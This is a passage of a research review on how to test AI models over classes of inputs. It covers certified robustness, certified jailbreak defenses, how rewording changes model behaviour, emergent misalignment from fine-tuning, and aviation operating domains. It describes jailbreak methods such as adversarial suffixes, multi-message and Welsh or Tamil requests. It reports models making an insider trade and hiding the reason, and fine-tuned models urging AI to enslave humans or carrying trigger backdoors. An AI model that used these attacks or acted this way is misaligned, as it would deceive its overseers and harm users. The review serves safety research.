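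The team then tested a certified model. Its developers had proved that, for 87% of test images, the model gives the correct original label to every image in the surrounding ball of radius 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched the people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but for many altered images it guaranteed a label that people considered wrong.

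Training for robustness made this problem worse. An undefended model gave the new label to 33% of the images that people relabeled at the 0.3 limit, while a model trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 gave it to none of them.

A limit of 0.4 is very generous, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. Some images also seem to lose their original labels at the usual CIFAR-10 limit, which is only about 0.03 on the same scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, tried to classify them. Their answers suggested that 727 images no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of those 727,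 the team's model and most of the people made the same mistake, because the image now seemed to show something else.

Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. People would score about 90% on the full set, assuming they correctly classified every image that the model did. The study was small, and the researchers were its subjects. The attacks also targeted an unusually robust model, and earlier work suggests that attacks on robust models are more likely to fool people too. But if even a few hundred labels are wrong, a classifier would have to give answers that people reject to get a perfect score on this benchmark.

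An ideal distance would place every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing this distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, we could classify a new image by comparing it with one labeled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

Shrinking the ball helps keep the label correct for every image inside it, but leaves out many images that should clearly get the same label. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a photograph by one pixel. People barely notice the shift, but for most photographs it is a large change in any Lp norm.

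### Inputs outside the ball

Attackers seldom have a reason to stay inside the ball. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A spammer can write a message from scratch, and someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers won't mind.

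*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the approach, arguing that robustness to small changes is a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses and that certificates end the cycle of new attacks breaking each new defense. That is a reasonable case for certificates, but a minimal requirement is mainly useful for ruling out systems, in this case classifiers with the real defect of failing inside such a small ball. A classifier that passes may still fail almost anywhere outside the ball.

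A robustness guarantee at the usual CIFAR-10 limit covers a ball containing at most about one in 10^3,618 of all possible images with the same dimensions, and even 10,000 such balls cover a negligible fraction. Most of the remaining images are noise that no camera would produce, but an attacker can send noise, and networks often classify it with high confidence.

Salvatore and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that the image belonged to a given class. They then measured how many dimensions these images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. The number tended to be lower for networks with higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks assigned far more images to a class than people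 would.

New photographs also fall outside the balls around the test images. A second picture of the same cat will differ from the first by more than the limit at many pixels. A developer can compute a new certificate around the second picture, but can't check that the answer is right without a label. If the new photographs come from the same distribution as the test images, the developer can expect about the same share of correct, certified answers, but this doesn't guarantee a correct or certified answer for any one photograph.

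Robustness to small changes around an input doesn't guarantee that a model classifies images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the models labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, each model matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The other participants' majority choice matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

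Two models that always disagree must average exactly 50% between them, so the models' scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately unusual, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

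### Distance between texts

For text, there are three common ways to define a ball, and each fits meaning badly.

| Distance | What the ball contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Every text within a set number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters | Two added letters turn "safe" into "unsafe" |
| Token changes | Every prompt that differs in at most a set number of tokens | One token can change the request, and a translation that keeps the request changes nearly all of them |
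| Embedding distance | Every point close to the list of numbers by which a model represents the text | Most of these points match no actual text, and the distances depend on the model |

"Is it safe to take these pills together?" and "Is it unsafe to take these pills together?" differ by only two characters but need opposite yes-or-no answers. The right answer for one text may therefore be wrong for another, even when both are in the same tiny ball.

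Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives two further reasons why the methods for images don't carry over easily to language models. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small fraction. A language model also writes its answer one token at a time, so a certificate for a whole answer would have to allow for each token's effect on all the later ones.

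### What certificates for language models prove

Most certificates for language models avoid that difficulty by covering a simpler decision, such as whether a prompt is safe or harmful. The proof can then be short, as it is for a defense called Erase-and-Check. Attackers sometimes add a string of odd tokens to the end of a harmful request so that a safety filter misses it. Erase-and-Check removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a set number, and runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

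Suppose the limit is 20 tokens. If the attacker adds no more than that, one of the versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request by itself, the defense will reject it with any ending of up to 20 tokens, which covers far more prompts than anyone could test.

However, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) stresses that these guarantees depend on where the attack is. The guarantee for Erase-and-Check holds only if the added text is one block of limited length at the end of the prompt. SmoothLLM runs a model on many copies of a prompt with random character changes, and its guarantee holds only if the attack is an added ending that stops working after a limited number of those changes. If an attacker rewords the request instead, neither proof applies, and the user gets whatever protection the underlying model provides.

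*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) counts changed tokens instead. Its method keeps a random selection of the tokens that carry the prompt's meaning, has a classifier label the result as safe or harmful, and repeats this to find the majority label. Suppose a prompt has 100 such tokens and each selection keeps 10. If an attacker replaces five tokens, about 58% of selections will contain none of the replacements, so the attacker can affect at most 42%. If the classifier labels 95% of selections from the original prompt harmful, at least 53% will still get that label after the attack. A sixth replacement would lower the guaranteed share to 47%, which is less than a majority, so the certificate covers up to five replacements.

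Larger selections make classification easier but weaken the guarantee. If each selection kept 50 tokens, a single replaced token would appear in half of them, and the method couldn't guarantee a majority. As with images, the method can certify a wrong label.

Some recent guarantees are probabilistic. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyzes the probability that a smoothing defense succeeds. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) model random changes, such as typos and altered formatting, as noise in the numbers inside the network. Their bounds hold with high probability over such changes, and they tested the approach on classification tasks with three open models. These bounds help predict the effect of accidental typos, but they don't cover an attacker who searches for a typo that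 makes the model fail.

A user who rephrases a request may change nearly every token. The certificate around the first prompt then doesn't cover the second, even if any person would treat the two requests alike.

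## Does a model treat alike the inputs that people treat alike?

A class defined by meaning would contain both a request and its paraphrase, however much their tokens differ. People expect the claim "the assistant refuses requests for X" to hold for any wording of the request, and a tester who tries a few wordings assumes that the model treats the others the same way.

A model may respond differently to requests that people consider the same, so passing a test with one wording is weak evidence that it will pass with another. It may also link inputs that people consider unrelated, so changing how it handles one kind of request can also change how it handles another.

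### One request in 200 wordings

In November 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published a prompt that gives an AI assistant the chance to trade on inside information. OpenAI's GPT-4 often made the illegal trade, then hid the reason for it when questioned. Henselmans and Libert reused this prompt in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (2026) to test how much its wording matters. They prepared 200 versions with the same meaning, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. They ran each version 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the trade.

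Aithos, the foundation behind the study, gives the detailed results in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*. The table shows four of the models. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| Model | Much shorter versions | Published prompt | Much longer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | lower | similar to other prompts of its length | higher |
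| Qwen 3 | about 0% | about 31% | very low |
| Llama 3.3 | near 0% | over 85% | high and erratic |

Four other models, including Claude Haiku 3, also did worst on the published prompt and versions of similar length. Aithos' text is inconsistent about Llama 3.3's rates on much longer prompts, which are high and variable in the detailed results but near zero in another passage.

The class "requests to trade on inside information" is thoroughly mixed for Llama 3.3, so results from one kind of prompt don't hold for the whole class. A tester who used only the published prompt would conclude that the model nearly always breaks the law in this situation, while one who used only the short versions would conclude that it almost never does.

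Henselmans and Libert suspect that the published prompt got into the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 and made them worse at handling it. But Claude Haiku 3, which Aithos says shouldn't have had access to the prompt, shows a milder version of the same peak. Aithos suggests that the prompt happens to combine length, structure and framing that reliably bring out the bad behavior. That seems likely to me, since Scheurer's team presumably published this scenario because it brought out the behavior in GPT-4. If researchers pick a wording because it causes failures, most rewordings will probably cause fewer, whether or not the original got into the training data. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same model with and without the prompt.

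Sonnet 4's clean record is good evidence about this one scenario. If the 200 versions were a random sample of possible wordings, the rule of three would put the share on which the model regularly makes the trade at no more than about 1.5%. But all 20,000 runs concern one dilemma about one kind of crime, so they are weak evidence about whether Sonnet 4 would, for example, help a user evade taxes.

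In an earlier study from the same foundation, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), three models went from never making the trade to making it 70% to 88% of the time after superficial edits. Another version of the study, *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, lists the kinds of edit across its 36 formulations, including new names for the characters, different punctuation and reworded sentences. Changes in wording and grammar had the largest effect.

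### The same request in another form

A user can also translate a request, spread it over several messages or put it in a picture. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, propose a standard for these cases. A system meets it if a safe response to any one input guarantees a safe response to every other input with the same meaning. This applies Hamlet and Taylor's homogeneity to meaning, and one test per request would be enough for a system that met the standard.

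Deciding which inputs belong in the class is harder, because there is no agreed measure of distance in meaning. Broomfield and colleagues count two inputs as equivalent if a clearly specified transformation, such as translation, turns one into the other and reasonably preserves its meaning, or if their embeddings are similar enough. In either case, both inputs must be equally harmful or harmless.

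Similarity alone can't divide inputs into classes, because small differences add up. "Is it safe to mix these pills?" is close to "What happens if I mix these pills?", which is close to "Which pills are dangerous to mix?", but the last question could come from someone with quite different intentions than the first. Requiring the inputs in a class to be equally harmful prevents some of this, but then somebody has to judge how harmful every input is.

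Broomfield and colleagues tested models available by 2024 on matched sets of harmful requests, sent either in a single message or spread over several. The average success rates were similar, at 21.0% for a single message and 24.1% for several, but the two forms often succeeded on different requests. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages, 8.3% worked only in a single message, and the other half worked both ways. Testing that model only with single messages would have missed many of its failures.

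The direction of the effect also depends on the model. Most models were more vulnerable to requests split across several images than to the same content in one image, but Gemini 1.5 Flash was slightly less so. Most were more vulnerable to written requests in Welsh or Tamil than in English, but the two Gemini models resisted all the Welsh and Tamil ones. When the Welsh or Tamil text was inside an image, attacks succeeded less often than in English. But the models understood only about 3% of those instructions, so the lower success rate doesn't show that the models were safer.

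The team also built a defense that makes the class easier to test. A model rewrites each input as a plain English instruction, and if the assistant refuses the rewritten version, the user gets a refusal. On two strong kinds of image attack against GPT-4o, this cut the success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. The rewriting turns all the forms into one that the developer can test thoroughly, instead of relying on the assistant to treat them alike. But if the rewriting drops the harmful part of a request, the assistant will judge a different request from the one the user sent.

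People don't always respond to meaning alone either. Broomfield and colleagues mention the framing effect, in which describing the same outcome positively or negatively changes what people choose. Still, few people would help with a crime just because the request came in three messages instead of one.

### A benchmark as an orbit

When testers find a wording that gets a harmful answer, developers often train the model to refuse it. The testers then need new wordings. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game between an *evaluator*, who sends prompts, and a *trainer*, who trains the model on them before the next round.

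They define a benchmark as everything the evaluator can reach from a starting prompt by repeatedly applying a set of transformations. Mathematicians call this the prompt's *orbit*. The transformations must form a *group*, meaning that applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying one from the set, and that each can be undone by one from the set. Such a benchmark is a class defined by a rule, so the evaluator can keep producing new members after the trainer has seen the old ones.

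The simplest version of the game places the prompts on a circle with a circumference of 1. Marking 15 evenly spaced points on the circle, numbered 0 to 14, makes the game easier to follow.

- The evaluator can move a prompt by a fifth of the circle, or three marks. Starting from 0, the orbit is the five points 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. The evaluator sends one per round, in that order.
- The trainer adds each prompt to the training data and can also add copies of the stored prompts, shifted by a third of the circle (five marks) or two thirds (ten marks). The trainer can use only one size of shift per round.
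- After training on a point, the model refuses every prompt closer to it than a distance ε, the reach of the training.

If the trainer shifts the prompt at 0, the copy lands either on 5, one mark from the evaluator's point at 6, or on 10, one mark from the evaluator's point at 9. The same happens from every other point in the orbit, so a shifted copy always lands one mark, or 1/15 of the circle, from the nearest evaluator's point. If ε is 1/15 or less, the shifted copies cover none of the evaluator's points. The trainer can only add the evaluator's prompts one at a time, and all five get past the model before it refuses any.

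If ε is slightly larger, say 0.08, a copy covers the point next to it. The trainer can then finish sooner.

| Round | Evaluator sends | Does the model already refuse it? | Trainer adds | Evaluator's points now covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | no | 3, plus copies of 0 and 3 at 10 and 13 | 0, 3, 9, 12 |
| 2 | 6 | no | 6 | all five |
| 3 | 9 | yes | | |

Only three prompts get through instead of five. For an evaluator with *p* equal steps around the circle and a trainer with *q*, the threshold is

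$$\varepsilon^{*}=\frac{\gcd(p,q)}{pq},$$

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Here *p* = 5 and *q* = 3, so the threshold is 1/15.

The trainer does much better when using the evaluator's own transformation. If both could move by a fifth of the circle, and the trainer could add every shifted copy at once, one round would be enough no matter how short the reach. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to keep some of their transformations secret.

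Real prompts don't lie on a circle, so the team checked whether rewordings behave like a mathematical group. Across seven models, a given kind of rewording moved the prompts' embeddings in a fairly regular way, and the opposite rewording roughly reversed the movement. The fit was imperfect, since applying one of the transformations twice restores the original text, but only about half of the relevant embedding space showed the same pattern. Everyday paraphrases probably fit less well, because a paraphrase can drop a detail that can't be recovered from the new wording.

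### How far refusal training spreads

The size of ε for real models has to be measured. Paul Wang and colleagues trained three small open models to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, then sampled ten responses to each of 2,999 other jailbreak prompts. They measured how far each test prompt was from the nearest training prompt in the model's embeddings. The last two columns of the table below give the refusal rates at the two ends of a curve fitted to the results.

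| Model | Average refusal before training | Average after | Close to a training prompt | Far from every training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 81% | about 100% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 74% | 87% | 26% |

The researchers conclude that the training generalizes only locally. Llama and Qwen fit that description well, since on prompts far from the training prompts they refused no more often than their average before training. Mistral fits it less well, because its refusal rate even on distant prompts was far above its average before training. The table also uses the distance measure that gave the strongest effect, and the decline was smaller with two other measures.

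Most of the 2,999 test prompts were chosen because they were close to the training set, and only 384 were drawn at random. This limits what can be concluded from the averages after training, which look impressive for only 47 examples. A developer who reported the 81% for Llama would be describing a class made up mostly of prompts like those the model had just learned to refuse.

This supports the team's complaint about fixed benchmarks, which can't distinguish a real fix from a memorized patch. A tester can partly tell them apart by trying prompts increasingly different from those the developer trained on, but outside testers seldom know which prompts those were.

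The results are also relevant to Llama 3.3's trouble with the insider-trading prompt, though the effect there is the opposite. Wang's team deliberately taught models to refuse certain prompts, and the models refused most often on prompts close to those. If the published insider-trading prompt leaked into Llama 3.3's training data, it may have come with examples of GPT-4 making the trade and nothing that taught the model to refuse. In both cases, what a model learns from a prompt could mostly affect its behavior on that prompt and similar ones.

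### When training on one task changes the others

The effects of training sometimes spread much further than anyone intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, describes the original experiment and adds new ones.

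The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. The researchers also asked it open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones.

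The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of the misaligned answers called for AI to enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero in weaker models. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4o was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

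Three controls help to narrow down the cause.

- Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, so training on code isn't enough.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but they didn't develop the same malice toward ordinary users. The insecure-code models mostly still refused harmful requests.
- In the most telling control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned either.

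Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers. Goodman's argument about "grue" helps explain why this is possible. The 6,000 examples fit the descriptions "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "harm the user" equally well. The developers had the first description in mind, but the model behaved partly in line with the second. The second description no longer fits when the user asks for flawed code.

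The spread isn't uniform, however. The researchers also trained models to continue lists of numbers. The example continuations came from a model instructed to be evil, so numbers such as 666 appeared often, but the training data left out those instructions. The trained models gave the most misaligned answers when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. The insecure-code models also gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer as Python code. So the inputs on which these models misbehave can't be classed by topic, or by format alone.

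This makes testing after fine-tuning difficult. A company that adapts a model for one task would naturally test it on that task, and perhaps ask a few general questions in an ordinary chat format. It could miss a problem that appears mostly when questions unrelated to the task resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger.

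Most of these experiments used artificial training data, much of it written by other models, so it is less clear how often the effect arises from the data companies normally use. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on incorrect answers written by people and saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

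### A shared feature inside the model

The same OpenAI study looked for something inside the model that could link insecure code to bad advice. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks this list down into a small number of active *features* from a very large dictionary. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and researchers try to interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

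Miles Wang and colleagues used the following method:

1. Run 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad data.
2. Rank the 2.1 million features by how much their average activity increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each of these features artificially to the original model, and record which ones make it misaligned.
4. Suppress the most effective features in the misaligned models, to check that their behavior improves.

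Of the ten features that stood out, the researchers call the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, including models trained on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car advice, for instance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

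People would describe these training sets by subject and see little connection between recommending a faulty brake repair and recommending a bank robbery. The model apparently represented both as things a certain kind of character would say. That link is also easy to weaken, since training on another 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

Later work supports the general account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) found related features in four open models, including ones for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

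Nadaf tested whether the link exists before any bad training. He gave an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated domains. When these directions were removed throughout a bad fine-tuning run, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the original directions to the untouched model produced misalignment up to 45.4% of the time.

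This is strong evidence that the directions matter in that model, but removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Betley's most telling control, which presents the same insecure code in an educational setting, gave a different result here. After training, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the model trained on the educational version. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training, but apparent intent may still matter less in some models than the GPT-4o results suggest.

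It is also unclear how much a "persona" explains. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account doesn't predict how coherent the character will be or whether that character explains all of the model's behavior.

### Could we use the model's own groupings?

If a model groups inputs differently than people do, we could try to define classes by its groupings instead of ours. A tester might define a class as all inputs that activate a certain feature above some level, or all inputs whose activations are close together. Boyd's account of natural kinds gives some reason to prefer such a class, because its members would share part of the mechanism that produces the behavior, not just a description that people find convenient.

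There is some evidence that a model's activations can help predict how it will behave on different inputs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning it on a narrow set of bad data. They could predict from these activations alone how well aligned its answers to the different questions would be after fine-tuning. A developer could use such predictions to decide which questions to test most heavily.

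*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes an internal score that guides a search toward fragile prompts, on which small changes alter a model's behavior. These prompts didn't fit any single category of wording. Sorting by surface features gave 12 clusters, but even the best had only about 1.08 times as many fragile cases as expected. The boundary between passing and failing may not match the categories people use for language, or the method of finding and sorting the prompts may have been too crude. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covered only one family of models.

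Researchers can also group inputs by models' results instead of their activations. *FailureScope* (2026) clusters tasks largely by which models fail on them, and finds structure that the models' individual pass rates can't explain. This requires running the models on every task first, so researchers can't place a new task in a cluster until they test the models on it or find another way to assign it.

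Activation-based classes can have a similar problem. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. If a tester defined a class as "inputs that strongly activate the refusal direction", the model would refuse nearly all of them. That definition is little better than "requests that the assistant refuses". A useful class has to be based on a feature that helps cause the behavior, rather than one that only records the decision.

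Even then, the features researchers find may depend on how they look for them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, where the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break down the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. If so, two auditors could divide the same model's inputs into different classes.

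Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. As a group, they tend to lie in a part of the activation space that does reappear. Auditors could therefore restrict themselves to stable features, or define a class by a whole region of the space. But rare details of wording were what mattered in the insider-trading tests, so ignoring the unstable features altogether would be risky.

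Anyone who defines classes by a model's activations has to redraw them for each new model. Fine-tuned versions of one model seem to have much in common. The OpenAI team used a single autoencoder for GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and Nadaf found closely matching directions in separately trained versions of Qwen. Vetter's team found features with similar themes in four different models, but the same inputs may not activate them. The class "requests for nerve gas" means the same thing for every model, but a test result for "inputs that activate the toxic persona feature" has no obvious meaning for the next one.

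People outside the company also need to understand the class. A regulator can forbid help with nerve gas, but can't sensibly write a rule about feature number 10 of one autoencoder. That feature's name, "toxic persona," makes it sound clearer than it is, because researchers chose the name after looking mainly at the texts that activate the feature most strongly. An input that activates it weakly might have little to do with toxic characters. An outside tester who can't see the activations can't check whether an input belongs to the class.

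Internal features are more promising as a way to divide a class that people have already defined. A tester could start with "requests for nerve gas", sort those requests by the activations they produce in the model, much as Oakden-Rayner's team clustered X-rays, and test each group separately. The claim would still be about requests for nerve gas, so a regulator could understand it. A poor grouping would waste some effort, but random samples from each group would still support a conclusion about the whole class. As with the X-rays, the sorting can miss a difference that matters, and it can't add wordings that nobody thought to include.

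## What does it take to define an operating domain?

Carmakers and aircraft manufacturers usually define input classes by external conditions, such as roads, light and weather. Drivers, pilots and regulators can understand these classes without looking inside the model. Engineers call such a class an *operational design domain*, or operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work.

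The idea of an operating domain began with automated driving. In SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, a domain includes restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and on which traffic or road features must be present or absent. A carmaker might limit its system to divided highways in daylight, without snow, at up to 60 km/h. The car must also detect when it is about to leave these conditions. At Level 3 it then prompts a person to take over, and at Level 4 it must be able to reach a safe state by itself. A usable domain therefore needs parameters with ranges, such as speed, exclusions, such as snow, and some way to detect that the system has left the domain.

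The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) adapted the idea for aircraft in its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2*, which covers models that stop learning before approval. EASA expects developers to define one domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the component that contains the model. Developers use the detailed domain to choose training data and to monitor incoming data during operation. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another.

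### Counting the combinations

Suppose a camera system has to find the runway during landing, and we define its domain by altitude, light and weather.

| Parameter | Permitted values | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 50 to 950 feet, in bands of 150 feet | 6 |
| Light | high sun, low sun, twilight, night | 4 |
| Weather | clear, haze, light rain, heavy rain, snow | 5 |

That makes 120 combinations. Excluding heavy rain and snow at night leaves 108. One landing in each would be enough only if every combination were homogeneous, which is unlikely when runways differ so much. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at 1% in each combination would take 299 tests without a failure per combination, or 32,292 in all. Each additional yes-or-no condition, such as a wet runway, doubles the total.

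Engineers often settle for testing every permitted *pair* of conditions. Here, 30 well-chosen tests can do that, but they leave 78 of the 108 combinations untested. If the camera fails only in light rain, with a low sun, below 200 feet, those 30 tests could easily miss the failure.

Real domains have more parameters. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses one with six ranges: the aircraft's distance from the runway, its vertical and lateral approach angles, and its roll, pitch and yaw. The domain also requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and no other runway that fits the approach. Dividing each range into just five bands gives 15,625 combinations. Of the 12,212 training images, only 7,868 (64%) were within the ranges, and those showed just 27 runways.

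### From conditions to images

An operating domain describes the aircraft's situation, but the model receives only pixels. Dirt on the lens or a badly calibrated camera can change the image while the altitude, light and weather stay in range.

Dario and colleagues built a domain monitor that rejects an image if the aircraft's position or orientation is out of range. The monitor couldn't check the weather because the image records didn't include it. It therefore couldn't detect the artificial fog that the researchers added to the images, even though the domain excludes fog.

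They compared it with two other monitors. One rejects images whose brightness, saturation, number of edges or variety of pixel values is unusual compared with the training images. The other rejects detections for which the model's internal values look unlike those from correct detections in training. The table shows how often the model was wrong on the images that each monitor rejected or accepted. It is calculated from the rates they report on 2,212 synthetic images without added fog or blur.

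| Monitor | Images rejected | Model wrong on rejected images | Model wrong on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

The model failed almost as often inside the domain as outside it, so these ranges do little to predict where this model fails. Together, the three monitors stopped about half the errors, but they also rejected 31% of all images even though the model was right about them. The error rates are high partly because the researchers used a small model and required it to locate the runway precisely.

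The image-statistics monitor was much better with heavy artificial fog, where it caught 96% of the errors. But it also rejected images that the model had handled correctly, and these false alarms made up two thirds of all the foggy images. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the errors.

### Should the claim be about conditions or inputs?

Engineers disagree about whether to define an operating domain by conditions in the world or by the model's inputs. Conditions have practical advantages. A pilot can plan a flight around visibility, and sensors that don't depend on the model can check position and speed against simple rules.

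The case for inputs is that the model's response depends on nothing else. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats the domain as a description of the model's input space. A model that has stopped learning gives the same response to the same input every time, so its probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_{x\,:\,f(x)\ne g(x)}\Pr(x),$$

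where *f(x)* is the model's response and *g(x)* the correct one. Two airports can meet the same altitude and weather limits but produce different images, and therefore different failure rates. For this reason, Pai considers a careful account of how often each input occurs to be a key part of defining the domain.

Some proposals connect the two levels. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) divides the system's domain among its subsystems and refines it for each layer of the design. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) carries requirements on the whole system down to the design of the dataset and model. Connecting the levels seems the most sensible approach, because pilots need limits they can understand and testers need images.

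But it makes the claim depend on the assumption that the test images represent what the camera will record under the stated conditions. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the system into requirements for the model.

### Drawing the boundary from data

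Experts usually write down the domain early in a project. They can often give a range for each parameter, but it is much harder to say which combinations belong. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary from recorded operating states instead:

1. Treat each recorded state, such as a particular combination of altitudes and speeds, as a point.
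2. Center a bell-shaped function on every point, with a value of 1 at the point and lower values farther away. Make it wider where other points are close by and narrower where the point is isolated.
3. Combine the values of these functions at a new state *x* into one membership score, α(*x*).
4. If some states are known to be outside the domain, shrink the nearby functions until the score at those states is below a chosen limit.
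5. Set a threshold on the resulting score using held-out records, so that at most a chosen share of similar future states falls outside the domain.

If α*ᵢ(x)* is the value from point *i*, the combined score is

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

For example, two nearby points that contribute 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

Christensen and colleagues tested this method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they already knew, using 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the true domain. However, the records did not cover large areas of that domain. With the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of states like the recorded ones, the method accepted only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal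 part.

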